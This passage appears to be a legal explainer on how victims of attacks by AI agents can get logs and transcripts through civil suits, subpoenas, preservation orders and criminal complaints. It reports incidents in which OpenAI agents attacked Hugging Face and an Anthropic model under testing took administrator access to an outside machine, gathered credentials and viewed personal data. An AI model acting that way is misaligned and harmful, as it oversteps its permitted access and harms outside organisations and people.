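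The victim normally has to sue to get the records. Each side in an American civil case can demand documents from the other and issue subpoenas to outside companies, such as a cloud host. A victim that doesn't know who attacked it can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for early subpoenas to identify the attacker. Hugging Face could have tried this in July, starting with the services the agents sent their traffic through, but it would probably have taken longer than the four days it took to learn the answer from OpenAI.

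The lawsuit also needs a legal basis. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue, but it generally requires intentional access without permission. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, and a court cannot hold the agents liable because they are not people. A negligence claim against OpenAI might avoid this problem. The victim could see the records without winning the case, as long as the case survived an early motion to dismiss.

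Courts have already ordered an AI developer to keep and produce logs on a large scale. In the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, a judge required the company from May to September 2025 to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Customers' conversations raise serious privacy concerns. OpenAI's transcripts of its own agents raise fewer, but they may contain more trade secrets, which courts often protect by letting only lawyers and named experts see the documents.

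A customer's prompts are harder to get from an inference host. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that store people's communications from giving the contents to a private party, even under a subpoena. How the Act applies to conversations with a model is not fully settled. If it applies, a victim could still seek account details and timestamps from the host, then demand the prompts from the customer. The Act would not protect a developer's own test runs in the same way, because no customer is involved.

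The police can get more records, because an American prosecutor can use a subpoena or a search warrant. Before obtaining a court order, the prosecutor can also require a communications provider to preserve records for 90 days, with a possible extension of another 90. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime, so a developer has a strong reason to stop its automatic deletions as soon as it learns of the investigation.

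Victims can't control what happens after they report a crime. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko says that prosecutors must investigate once a victim of AI agents files a criminal complaint. This is roughly true in some countries, such as Germany and Italy, but American prosecutors can decline a case. Police may also keep their findings secret for years, so a victim that needs to know whether its customers are still in danger may learn more by filing a civil suit or asking the developer directly.

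All these routes depend on the victim knowing that something happened. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model gained administrator access to an outside organisation's machine in January, collected more credentials and viewed one person's personal information. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* reports that nobody at Anthropic noticed until August. Unless the organisation noticed the intrusion on its own, it had no reason to send a preservation letter before any 30-day logs expired.
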